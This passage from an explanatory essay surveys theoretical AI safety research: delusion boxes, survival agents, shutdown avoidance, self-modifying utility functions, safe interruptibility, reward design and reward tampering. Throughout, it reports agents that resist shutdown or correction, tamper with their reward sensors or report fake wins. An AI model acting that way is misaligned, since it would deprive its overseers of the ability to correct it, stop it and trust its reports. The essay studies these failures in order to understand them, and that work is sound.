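3. Suppose the reward is 1. If the original code were not running, the simpleton would be, and the simpleton sets the box to 0. So $r_t = 1$ implies $c_{t-1} = c_0$.
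4. The two utilities are equal at every step, so the same plans are best for both agents.

An agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so it can increase its total reward only by surviving for more steps. A robot that gets a reward of 0.6 per step for cleaning might risk damaging its circuits for a task that gives 0.9. Once it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, it has no reason to risk damage for any task.

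Step 3 holds only if the simpleton sets the box to 0. If it set the box to 1, the situation would match the Simpleton Gambit: the reward-seeking agent would lose nothing by becoming a simpleton, while the survival agent would still resist the change. The reward-seeking agent protects its code only because it expects less reward without it.

Ring and Orseau nevertheless claim that optimal reward-seeking agents in the real world can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This is plausible for shutdown, since a robot that is off can't operate a delusion box. It is less clear for reprogramming, which might leave the robot with just as much reward. As with the knowledge-seeking agent, they proved nothing about the version of the reward-seeking agent that has to learn.

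A survival agent may stop exploring. In Ring and Orseau's example, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the danger later passes.

The other agents in their comparison also have reasons to survive. A goal-seeking agent may try to make itself safe while it uses the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeking agent has to blind itself to use the box, so it then can't see danger coming. Even the knowledge-seeking agent, which has no lasting use for the box, must stop the environment from changing its code to keep learning. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent is more than a survival agent, because staying alive does not guarantee that it will learn anything. But an agent that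 is safe from self-delusion can evidently still have a reason to resist shutdown.

### Death as missing probability

Ring and Orseau had to add mortality to the model, but Martin, Everitt and Hutter argued in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that AIXI's mathematics already included it.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers as possible environments stop producing output at some point. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to everything it might observe next can therefore add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. Suppose that after some action AIXI gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is missing, and Martin and colleagues interpret it as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die:

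$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, $e$ runs over the possible pairs of observation and reward, and $\nu$ is the semimeasure. The interpretation is natural because an agent in this theory is a rule for choosing an action after each observation. If no observation comes, the rule has no input and the loop stops.

Martin and colleagues then prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability in such an environment is treated as the probability of entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI can therefore take its death into account without having an explicit concept of death that its designers could find.

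A reward of 0 is good or bad only relative to the other rewards an agent could get. Suppose a robot will earn 0.8 at each of ten more steps if it stays on. Staying on is worth 8 and being switched off is worth 0, so the robot avoids the off switch. Now suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The robot will now earn −0.2 per step, which makes staying on worth −2. Being switched off is still worth 0, so the robot seeks the off switch.

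| | Original rewards | 1 subtracted from every reward while alive | 1 subtracted after death as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on for ten steps | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Switch off now | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In standard reinforcement learning theory, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of every policy equally, so it changes no decision. Here the constant is not subtracted after the agent dies, so the subtraction can change the agent's choice, although multiplying all the rewards by a positive number cannot. The last column shows that a designer can restore the original preference by giving the agent an explicit death state whose reward is reduced by the same constant.

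Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death when some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Neither result rules out risking death for a higher expected reward. If a dangerous job gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps but carries a 10% risk of death at the start, its expected total reward is 9, and the robot prefers it to the safe job worth 8.

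They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself to superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe means of self-destruction is a serious design problem. For example, an agent that couldn't reach its own switch might do something alarming to make its operators switch it off.

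AIXI's evidence about death is biased because it observes only the histories in which it survives. If two hypotheses differ only in that one includes a 10% chance of death at each step, every step AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one by 0.9. After 20 steps, those odds have fallen to about 12% of their starting value. Only the agent's death could raise them. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the path it follows, however dangerous that path is.

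This doesn't make AIXI believe it is immortal. If it has never jumped off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about what jumping would do, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, an agent that had survived many attempts to switch it off would stop treating the switch as a threat, but one that had always kept away from the switch might continue to avoid it.

### Agents that can change their own goals

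The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way.

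In one version of their model, each action includes a choice of the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time and knows what the change will do. Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it send a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent that might face this choice:

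- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what its altered self would do.

*Universal agents and utility functions* describes the hedonistic and ignorant versions using an agent that reads its goals from a screen. The hedonistic version anticipates what the screen will show later, while the ignorant version acts as though the screen will never change.

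Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing good chess. A modified version that was content with every result would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of sending the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent counts a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess, so it is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the present step and a discounted total of 0.9 for all the careless play that follows, so it does not change its utility function.

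Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no changes, but even the ignorant agent has such a policy. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. They associate the hedonistic calculation with reinforcement learning and advise designers to take extra care to avoid it.

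Once the hedonistic chess agent has sent the command, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, it becomes a survival agent that is hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to shutdown, and Everitt and colleagues don't work out when each outcome occurs. The outcome presumably depends on whether the new function also gives a value of 1 to being switched off.

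The realistic agent, by contrast, will resist correction if its designers discover that they gave it the wrong utility function, for the same reason that it would not make such a change on its own. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploration usually sacrifices some expected utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

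### Interruption and the learning rule

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. Everitt and colleagues mention Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms that use fixed rules to change an agent's choices as it gains experience. The rule an agent follows matters when an operator repeatedly stops it, a problem that Laurent Orseau, by then at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016).

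In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and bring it in, so the robot might learn to stay indoors even in good weather. They wanted agents that would learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. When the operator's signal is on, a separate interruption policy chooses the action with probability $\theta_t$, and otherwise the agent chooses for itself. The probability $\theta_t$ rises toward 1, but slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. Let $h_t$ be a history that includes these interruptions. The agent's own policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if

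$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

as time goes on. $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from that point with no further interruptions, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ is the best value that any policy could achieve without them. In other words, the agent has to learn from an interrupted life how to act well in an uninterrupted one.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the action produces a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, each algorithm moves its estimate toward a target:

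$$\text{Q-learning:}\;\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\;\; r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning's target uses the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa's target uses $a'$, the action the agent takes next.

Suppose sorting boxes indoors is worth 0.6. Going into the yard earns nothing, but from there fetching a box is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. The operator makes the robot turn back half the time, and there is no discounting. Q-learning values going out at the larger of 1 and 0, which is 1, so the robot goes out whenever it has the choice. Sarsa's estimate settles at the average, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to avoid interruption by staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible too by calculating its target with the action the robot would have chosen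 if nobody had interrupted it.

AIXI is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it can stop exploring too early, even if nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong instead used another uncomputable agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, which keeps exploring at random in bursts. They showed that such an agent can be safely interruptible in all deterministic computable environments, in the weaker sense that its average shortfall approaches zero.

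These guarantees depend on how the operator interrupts the agent. Because the operator overrides the robot's action, the robot treats turning back as its own choice. If the operator cut the power instead, and the robot later found itself indoors without a reward, Q-learning would treat this as something that happens in the yard, and its estimate for going out would also fall to 0.5. The definition doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because the agent has to come back and continue learning.

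Q-learning disregards the operator's overrides for much the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its code. Both calculate as if their own policy will keep choosing their actions, although it may not. The realistic agent predicts its future correctly, so it has a reason to resist changes to its code. An agent that predicts its own behavior better can therefore be harder to correct. Intelligence still matters, because a robot can't guard a switch it doesn't understand. But two equally capable robots may treat the switch differently because of one term in a learning rule or where zero falls on the reward scale.

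Small experiments might therefore fail to show shutdown avoidance even when the agent is capable of it and can reach the switch. The learning rule may not account for interruptions, or the rewards may make being off no worse than being on. Anyone who tests for shutdown avoidance, in a gridworld or a language model, has to rule out both explanations before concluding anything from an agent that leaves the switch alone.

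## Whose purpose a reward expresses

The results on optimal agents describe what would maximize a given reward. An agent that falsifies its reward has succeeded by that measure, so anyone who calls the outcome a failure must be using another standard. On the agent-centric reading, reward defines what the agent is trying to achieve. On the designer-centric reading, reward is the designer's imperfect way of telling the agent what the designer wants. These readings don't divide the field neatly into AIXI and Alberta researchers. If they did, that difference alone might explain why the two groups disagreed about risk, whatever their experiments showed.

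### One textbook, both readings

Sutton and Barto use both an agent-centric and a designer-centric reading of reward within a page of their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They begin with the agent-centric reading, stating the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives, and writing that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". They then call the reward "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved" and warn that it must truly indicate what the designer wants. One of their examples is a negative reward for a robot when somebody yells at it, which makes that person part of the reward process. The hypothesis has critics within the field, including Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), whose *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* counts it among the dogmas that have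 conditioned modern research.

The textbook's rule that the reward computation must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily" still allows the agent to influence its reward. The can-collecting robot changes its reward whenever it picks up a can, but it cannot set the reward to whatever it likes. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, whatever the agent knows, and the robot may know exactly how its designers calculate the reward. Sutton and Barto compare this to knowing how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

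This rule removes tampering from the problem. The textbook describes an environment by a fixed function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and reward $r$. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on what its camera shows. The person who specifies $p$ can treat the camera in two ways.

One option is to leave the camera's condition out of the list of states. No action can then cover the camera, so the question never comes up.

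The other is to include a state in which something covers the camera. Suppose cleaning earns 0.6 per step, covering the camera takes one step that earns nothing, and every step after that earns 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and covering the camera is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The best policy covers the camera, and standard algorithms find it easily. The reward computation defines the task, so this robot has solved its task well. Nothing in the model represents the clean floor that the owner wanted. Describing the outcome as a failure requires a second reward function that represents what the designer intended.

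Defenders of the convention usually call it a modeling choice that makes no claim about physical machines. Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes, and that one complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. As an exercise, they ask readers whether a driver acts on the accelerator, on the road through the tires, or on the muscles of the leg.

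In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues divide the environment into an external part and an internal part, which for an animal includes its muscles and the brain systems that generate reward signals. All of an animal's reward signals therefore come from inside its body, but still from outside the "agent" in the technical sense. They add that this division doesn't materially change the theory, in which the source and meaning of a reward are irrelevant.

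The defense is logically sound, since writing down $p$ does not imply that a real camera is out of reach. But a researcher who studies only problems with a protected reward will gather no evidence about unprotected ones. Singh and colleagues mention in passing that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they lack nothing. In such an experiment, the experimenter has connected the animal's behavior to a part of its internal environment that the convention treats as beyond its control.

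Some researchers, including the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, have argued that the reward belongs inside the agent rather than in the environment. Mathewson (2024) compares the two choices in *The Reward Problem*. A reward in the environment lets researchers compare several agents against one standard. A reward inside the agent makes that comparison impossible, but researchers don't have to design a new reward for every environment, which matters for agents that work in the real world. A reward inside the agent can still be protected from tampering. In the version Mathewson describes, an outer process such as evolution builds the reward function, and the agent cannot directly modify it during its lifetime.

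### When the best reward differs from the goal

The designer-centric reading became a research program when people began to treat the reward as something to choose. Singh and colleagues separate the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which an outsider judges its life. For a given agent $A$, the optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

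Here $h$ is the whole history of the agent's life when it learns from $r_A$, $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, and the average runs over the environments the agent might be born into.

In the first experiment, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens one, the box stays half-open for one step. The agent can eat during that step, and then the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent uses Q-learning and has to discover where the boxes are.

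In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions for the one that produced the most meals. They compared it with the best function that rewarded only eating, which gave one value to every state just after a meal and a lower value to every hungry state.

| State | Best reward function | Best function based only on eating |
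| --- | --- | --- |
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function gives a hungry agent a slightly higher reward for opening a box than for anything else it can do. An agent that learned from it "played" with the empty boxes during the first half of its life, so it already knew how to open them when food arrived. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which produces more meals in most of these environments. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

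Part of this result follows from the definition of the optimal reward function, which can never do worse on average than any other function in the search. The experiment shows how large the gap is and what kind of reward produces it. It also shows how easily a helpful reward becomes a harmful one. Some functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat. The agent's reward favored this behavior, even though it was a failure by the outsider's measure.

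The gap between the reward and the goal exists because the agent is bounded. If an agent planned perfectly for the expected number of meals, no other reward could lead it to eat more. Someone who studied only that agent would have no reason on these grounds to separate the reward from the goal. Research on bounded agents, in which one of the textbook's authors took part, thus arrived at the distinction that the word "tampering" depends on. But the experiment gave its agent no way to alter the reward.

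### When the designer makes mistakes

In that work the designer knows the goal and picks a different reward on purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers the opposite case, where the agent may plan well but the designer is limited. In its main example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass where possible. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt and grass. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and the shortest route crosses it.

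They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote down for each kind of terrain and $w^*$ the weights that express her real wishes. Their model of Alice is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ counts how much of each terrain the robot would cross in the training environment if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer Alice is. In words, she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behavior, by her real standards, in the environments she had in mind. The robot then reasons backward from what she wrote to what she might have meant.

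Suppose the designer's reward function takes the robot over 10 squares of dirt, no grass and no lava. Under one hypothesis she doesn't care about lava, and under another each square of lava is worth −100. The training maps contained no lava, so $w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ is identical under both, and her choice of reward function doesn't favor either hypothesis. The robot can recognize that it doesn't know how she values lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it plan for the worst plausible hypothesis, which leads it around the lava.

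They tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that took the reward literally drove into lava more often than robots that used the inference, even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. In another variation, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed over lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot relied on whichever sensor Alice's reward referred to, while the robot that used the inference went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

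Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the readings into dirt, grass and target. The literal robot had a fair chance of mistaking a lava square for a target. The other robot's inference became harder because it had to work from the classifier's categories instead of the raw readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method can't succeed unless the robot's hypotheses include something close to what the designer wants.

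It also depends on designers being good but fallible, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of how fallible they are. The researchers surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, thirst returned with 10% probability at each step, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

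For 53% of participants, the best policy under the reward they submitted was the wrong policy in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant set the reward at 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. This works when the food and water are in neighboring corners. In the hardest arrangement, the agent has only a 0.9⁹ chance, or about 39%, of finishing the 9-step walk between them without becoming thirsty. It gets more reward by staying at the water forever, hungry, for 0.5 a step.

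Booth and colleagues trace such errors to a habit of ranking states by how good each one is. Most of the experts (83%) ranked the four states this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. Almost all of them (97%) also added rewards for intermediate steps, though every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone. This goes against the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook to reward what you want achieved, not how to achieve it, but Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto also break this rule when they add an exploration bonus to one of their own agents. The study used a single task and allowed only an hour. Still, more than half of the trained participants failed to express a simple goal with four numbers in a very small environment.

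Even a designer who makes no mistakes may be unable to express the task as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine another Alice, who thinks of a task, and a learner called Bob, who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. They ask which tasks she can convey if the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One task she can't convey is "always move in the same direction", where any of four directions will do.

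A smaller case shows why. A robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and in each room it can vacuum or mop. Its owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, either way round. Let $K$ and $H$ be the total reward from the kitchen and the hall. Both acceptable policies must earn the maximum, $M$:

$$K(\text{vacuum}) + H(\text{mop}) = M \qquad K(\text{mop}) + H(\text{vacuum}) = M$$

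Adding these gives $2M$. The rewards for the two unacceptable policies, vacuuming both rooms and mopping both rooms, are made up of the same four terms, so they also add up to $2M$. Neither policy can earn more than the maximum, $M$, so both earn exactly $M$. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. The owner could avoid this by letting the reward depend on what the robot did in the other room.

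Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. The procedure requires Alice to know Bob's environment exactly. They prove that even if she can express a task with a reward function in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that works in both. This is a problem for a robot whose owner will take it to a house nobody has modeled.

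Later work has kept the same structure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent doesn't know the true reward and optimizes a proxy, which the designer might infer from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. In the model, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward, so the designer cannot have patched the proxy against that environment's loopholes. David Silver and Sutton have also proposed a reward that adapts over time.

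All these failures involve either gaming or tasks that the reward cannot express. Tampering would count as a failure under the designer-centric reading, but the experiments based on that reading kept the textbook's boundary, which puts the reward process out of the agent's reach. A researcher's choice of reading is separate from whether the agent can reach its reward process, and tampering shows up as a problem only when someone combines the designer's standard with a reachable reward process.

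### Reward as a cause of behavior

Both readings treat reward as the expression of some purpose. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it needn't be one. His essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network's policy directly. In the simplest of these, called REINFORCE, the network's parameters $\theta$ change after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

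The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The return $G$, scaled by a small constant $\alpha$, sets how far the parameters move in that direction. In this rule, reward multiplies a change to the network. The network may never receive the reward as an input, and the rule does not require it to represent reward at all.

Turner asks readers to replace the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever was happening in the network, which probably concerned trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates and that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because training strengthened its tendency to put trash away, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons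 and leaves the trash.

He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He concedes that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects equally for everything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal was the only red object in training, then training also selected for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

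This directly challenges limit analysis. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, since AIXI maximizes reward by construction, but he denies that real agents approach AIXI as they become more capable. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. An agent that avoids a drug, for example, doesn't receive the reward that would teach it to want the drug.

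In the replies to the essay, one commenter objected that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favor pursuing reward over time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that limited exploration wouldn't plausibly preserve the intended goal unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden argued similarly that if an AI can almost always score slightly better by working out what will please a human rater, small mismatches between the ratings and the task will keep pushing it toward pursuing reward.

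The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the mismatch. If the dust sensor and camera give a robot the right score on 999 days out of 1,000, a reward-seeking policy can do better on only one day, and that advantage may be too small to overcome the habits that formed first. Steve Byrnes, who studies learning in brains, replied similarly that other things aren't equal, since details of the algorithm can favor one policy even when another earns slightly more. He still would have softened Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily try". Richard Ngo agreed about exploration but thought Turner had overstated how many people were making the mistake.

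A different objection concerns agents that plan with a model of the world. Turner had suggested that an agent might avoid a tempting reward because it foresees how the reward would change it. Jacob Cannell answered that an agent able to predict this could also predict the reward and would go and get it unless some other consideration stopped it. AIXI is the extreme case of such an agent. Turner's argument is strongest for networks trained without planning and weakest for planners with a built-in, explicit estimate of future reward. Cohen's argument, described earlier, covers these planners.

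Turner now thinks deliberate reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise on its own from ordinary training. He had reasoned that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He also denies that the "reward hacking" common in language models refutes his essay's claim, which was about agents that want the reward signal itself. He considers nearly all of this behavior reward gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution to the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program.

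### A cleaning robot covers its camera

The three readings lead to different conclusions about the robot whose camera helps to determine its reward. Suppose nothing blocked the camera during training, and the robot now works in a house where a towel hangs within reach. As before, cleaning earns 0.6 per step and a covered camera would earn 1.

If reward defines the robot's goal, the robot will cover the camera with the towel once it can plan far enough ahead and knows what that would do. Its good behavior so far would then show only that it hadn't yet worked this out. This reading makes tampering easy to predict, but it can't explain why anyone should object without appealing to the owner's wishes, which aren't part of the reading.

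A robot that uses inverse reward design would find that two hypotheses fit its training equally well. Its designer might want a clean picture or a clean floor. Cleaning is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses, while covering the camera is worth 1 if the designer wants a clean picture and 0 if the designer wants a clean floor. If the robot planned for the worst case, it would compare 0.6 with 0 and keep cleaning. If it planned for the average, it would cover the camera once it was more than 60% sure that the designer wanted a clean picture.

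Cohen and Hutter's agent, which puts a piece of paper in front of its camera, considers the same two hypotheses but behaves in the opposite way. It continues to receive rewards and treats them as decisive, so it can test which hypothesis is right by covering the camera. The inverse-reward robot received a reward function once, before it started work, and no signal it can alter will ever show which hypothesis is right. Its safety comes from this arrangement as much as from its caution. It must also be able to represent a clean floor separately from a picture of one, because if its hypotheses are all about patterns of pixels, a good enough photograph satisfies all of them.

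On Turner's account, the robot's behavior depends on what it was doing when it earned rewards in training. It was always cleaning, so it may understand that covering its camera with the towel would earn a high reward and still leave the towel on its hook. But if a towel had once fallen across the lens by accident, the high reward would have reinforced whatever the robot had just done. If a robot stops learning before it leaves the factory, its designer can guard against such accidents. But the Alberta researchers want agents that never stop learning. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally covering its camera at each step has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a million steps, and each accident could start a habit.

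Even a robot with no interest in reward might cover its camera. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks in a footnote that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot that wanted clean floors would have that motive if its owner were retraining it to clean less often. Someone could not tell just from seeing the towel over the lens whether the robot wanted the reward, had picked up a habit or was resisting correction. Turner's definition suggests testing this by offering the robot a clean floor with no reward and a reward with no clean floor.

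Turner's argument also changes how to read the small experiments. The convergence guarantees apply to a simple Q-learning agent with a table of states and actions, like the one that played with boxes. It can try everything many times without breaking anything. If its floor had contained a reachable switch that set its reward to the maximum, it would very probably have found the switch and kept using it. The absence of such a switch is therefore a better explanation than a lack of intelligence for why these agents didn't tamper with their reward.

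## What unlimited computation adds to the analysis, and what it leaves out

If an ordinary Q-learning agent would find a reachable switch that maximizes its reward, then unlimited computation may not be why the theory of optimal agents exposed tampering. Those agents are also unusual in that they consider every computable environment and, in the versions Ring and Orseau studied, their actions can alter their sensors or code. The explanation under test, that optimal planning exposed the failures, could be wrong even if the theorists did see them early.

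### The case for idealized models

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Hibbard defended the study of idealized agents by comparing it with older work in physics and computing. Engineers make AI systems safe mostly through testing and formal verification, which both need a particular system to work on, but theoretical work can start before that system exists. Eric Drexler coined the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of devices that physical law permits but nobody can yet build. For example, Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that the laws of physics allow the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fit on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

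The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because every rocket obeys the laws of motion, but an AI system need not maximize reward, and the analysis of AIXI covers only systems that do. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are stretching Drexler's term and that these models might never lead to useful designs. Their comparison with Butler Lampson's work is closer. In 1973 Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. That problem was worth solving whether or not every program leaks.

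Two defenders of exploratory engineering exclude the original AIXI from the method because it is uncomputable. They rely instead on finite variants, which assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information. They count among their results Daniel Dewey's 2011 argument that AIXI-like agents would find and modify whatever generates their rewards, for instance by replacing human users with a more reliable mechanism. A finite amount of computation can still be far more than anyone will ever have, but they thought the method's conclusions would hold without infinite computation.

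A bolder defense holds that real systems are heading toward the ideal. Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum that passes through human-level AI and superintelligence. AIXI Labs, a safety organization that started in 2026, believes that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons that never stop learning converge toward some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. It plans to develop safeguards for variants of AIXI and then apply them to agents built on language models. Its founders concede that the convergence claim needs more rigor and that they don't know how close the match will be. The claim fits the agents of the Alberta Plan better than today's language models, whose reinforcement learning mostly happens in separate episodes before release.

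*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides some support for it. Earlier agents with comparable proofs, including AIXI, build a model of the environment. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has no such model and doesn't plan. It predicts the return of each available action directly from its history, much as Q-learning does, and takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it occasionally chooses at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best return still achievable, if its candidate predictors include the true one.

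An agent that close to optimal must tamper if tampering returns enough more than honest work. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, honest work returns at most 0.6, and tampering remains available and returns 1. Any agent within 0.1 of the best return must then tamper, whether or not it has a model of its camera or anything like a desire for reward. This is consistent with Turner's argument that real agents don't explore enough for such guarantees to apply. AIQI explores forever, and no computer could run the full version, although Kim and Lee also tested a computable approximation.

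### Mistakes that cannot be undone

AIXI Labs objects that textbook reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity. Roughly, an environment is ergodic if the agent can always get back to where it was. This rules out traps, which are states or groups of states that the agent can enter but never leave.

A robot with two states, working and broken, is enough to show the difference. While it works, it can clean for a reward of 0.6 per step or press an unfamiliar button. The button either starts a turbo mode that earns 1 per step or breaks the robot, which then earns nothing. The robot has 10,000 steps left.

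Suppose that at each step there is a 10% chance that someone notices a broken robot and repairs it. A robot that presses a bad button then loses about 11 steps of cleaning, or 6.6 units of reward. If nobody ever repairs it, it loses all the reward it would have earned.

| | Gain if the button is good | Loss if the button is bad | Press if the chance of a good button exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
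| Someone repairs the robot | 4,000 | 6.6 | 0.2% |
| Nobody repairs it | 4,000 | 6,000 | 60% |

When repairs are available, the robot can learn by trying everything. Without them, it can't safely learn about the button by trial and error, because pressing it may break the robot permanently. If the robot doesn't press the button, it never finds out whether it gave up 4,000 units. It has to judge from indirect evidence, such as a warning label or what happened to another robot.

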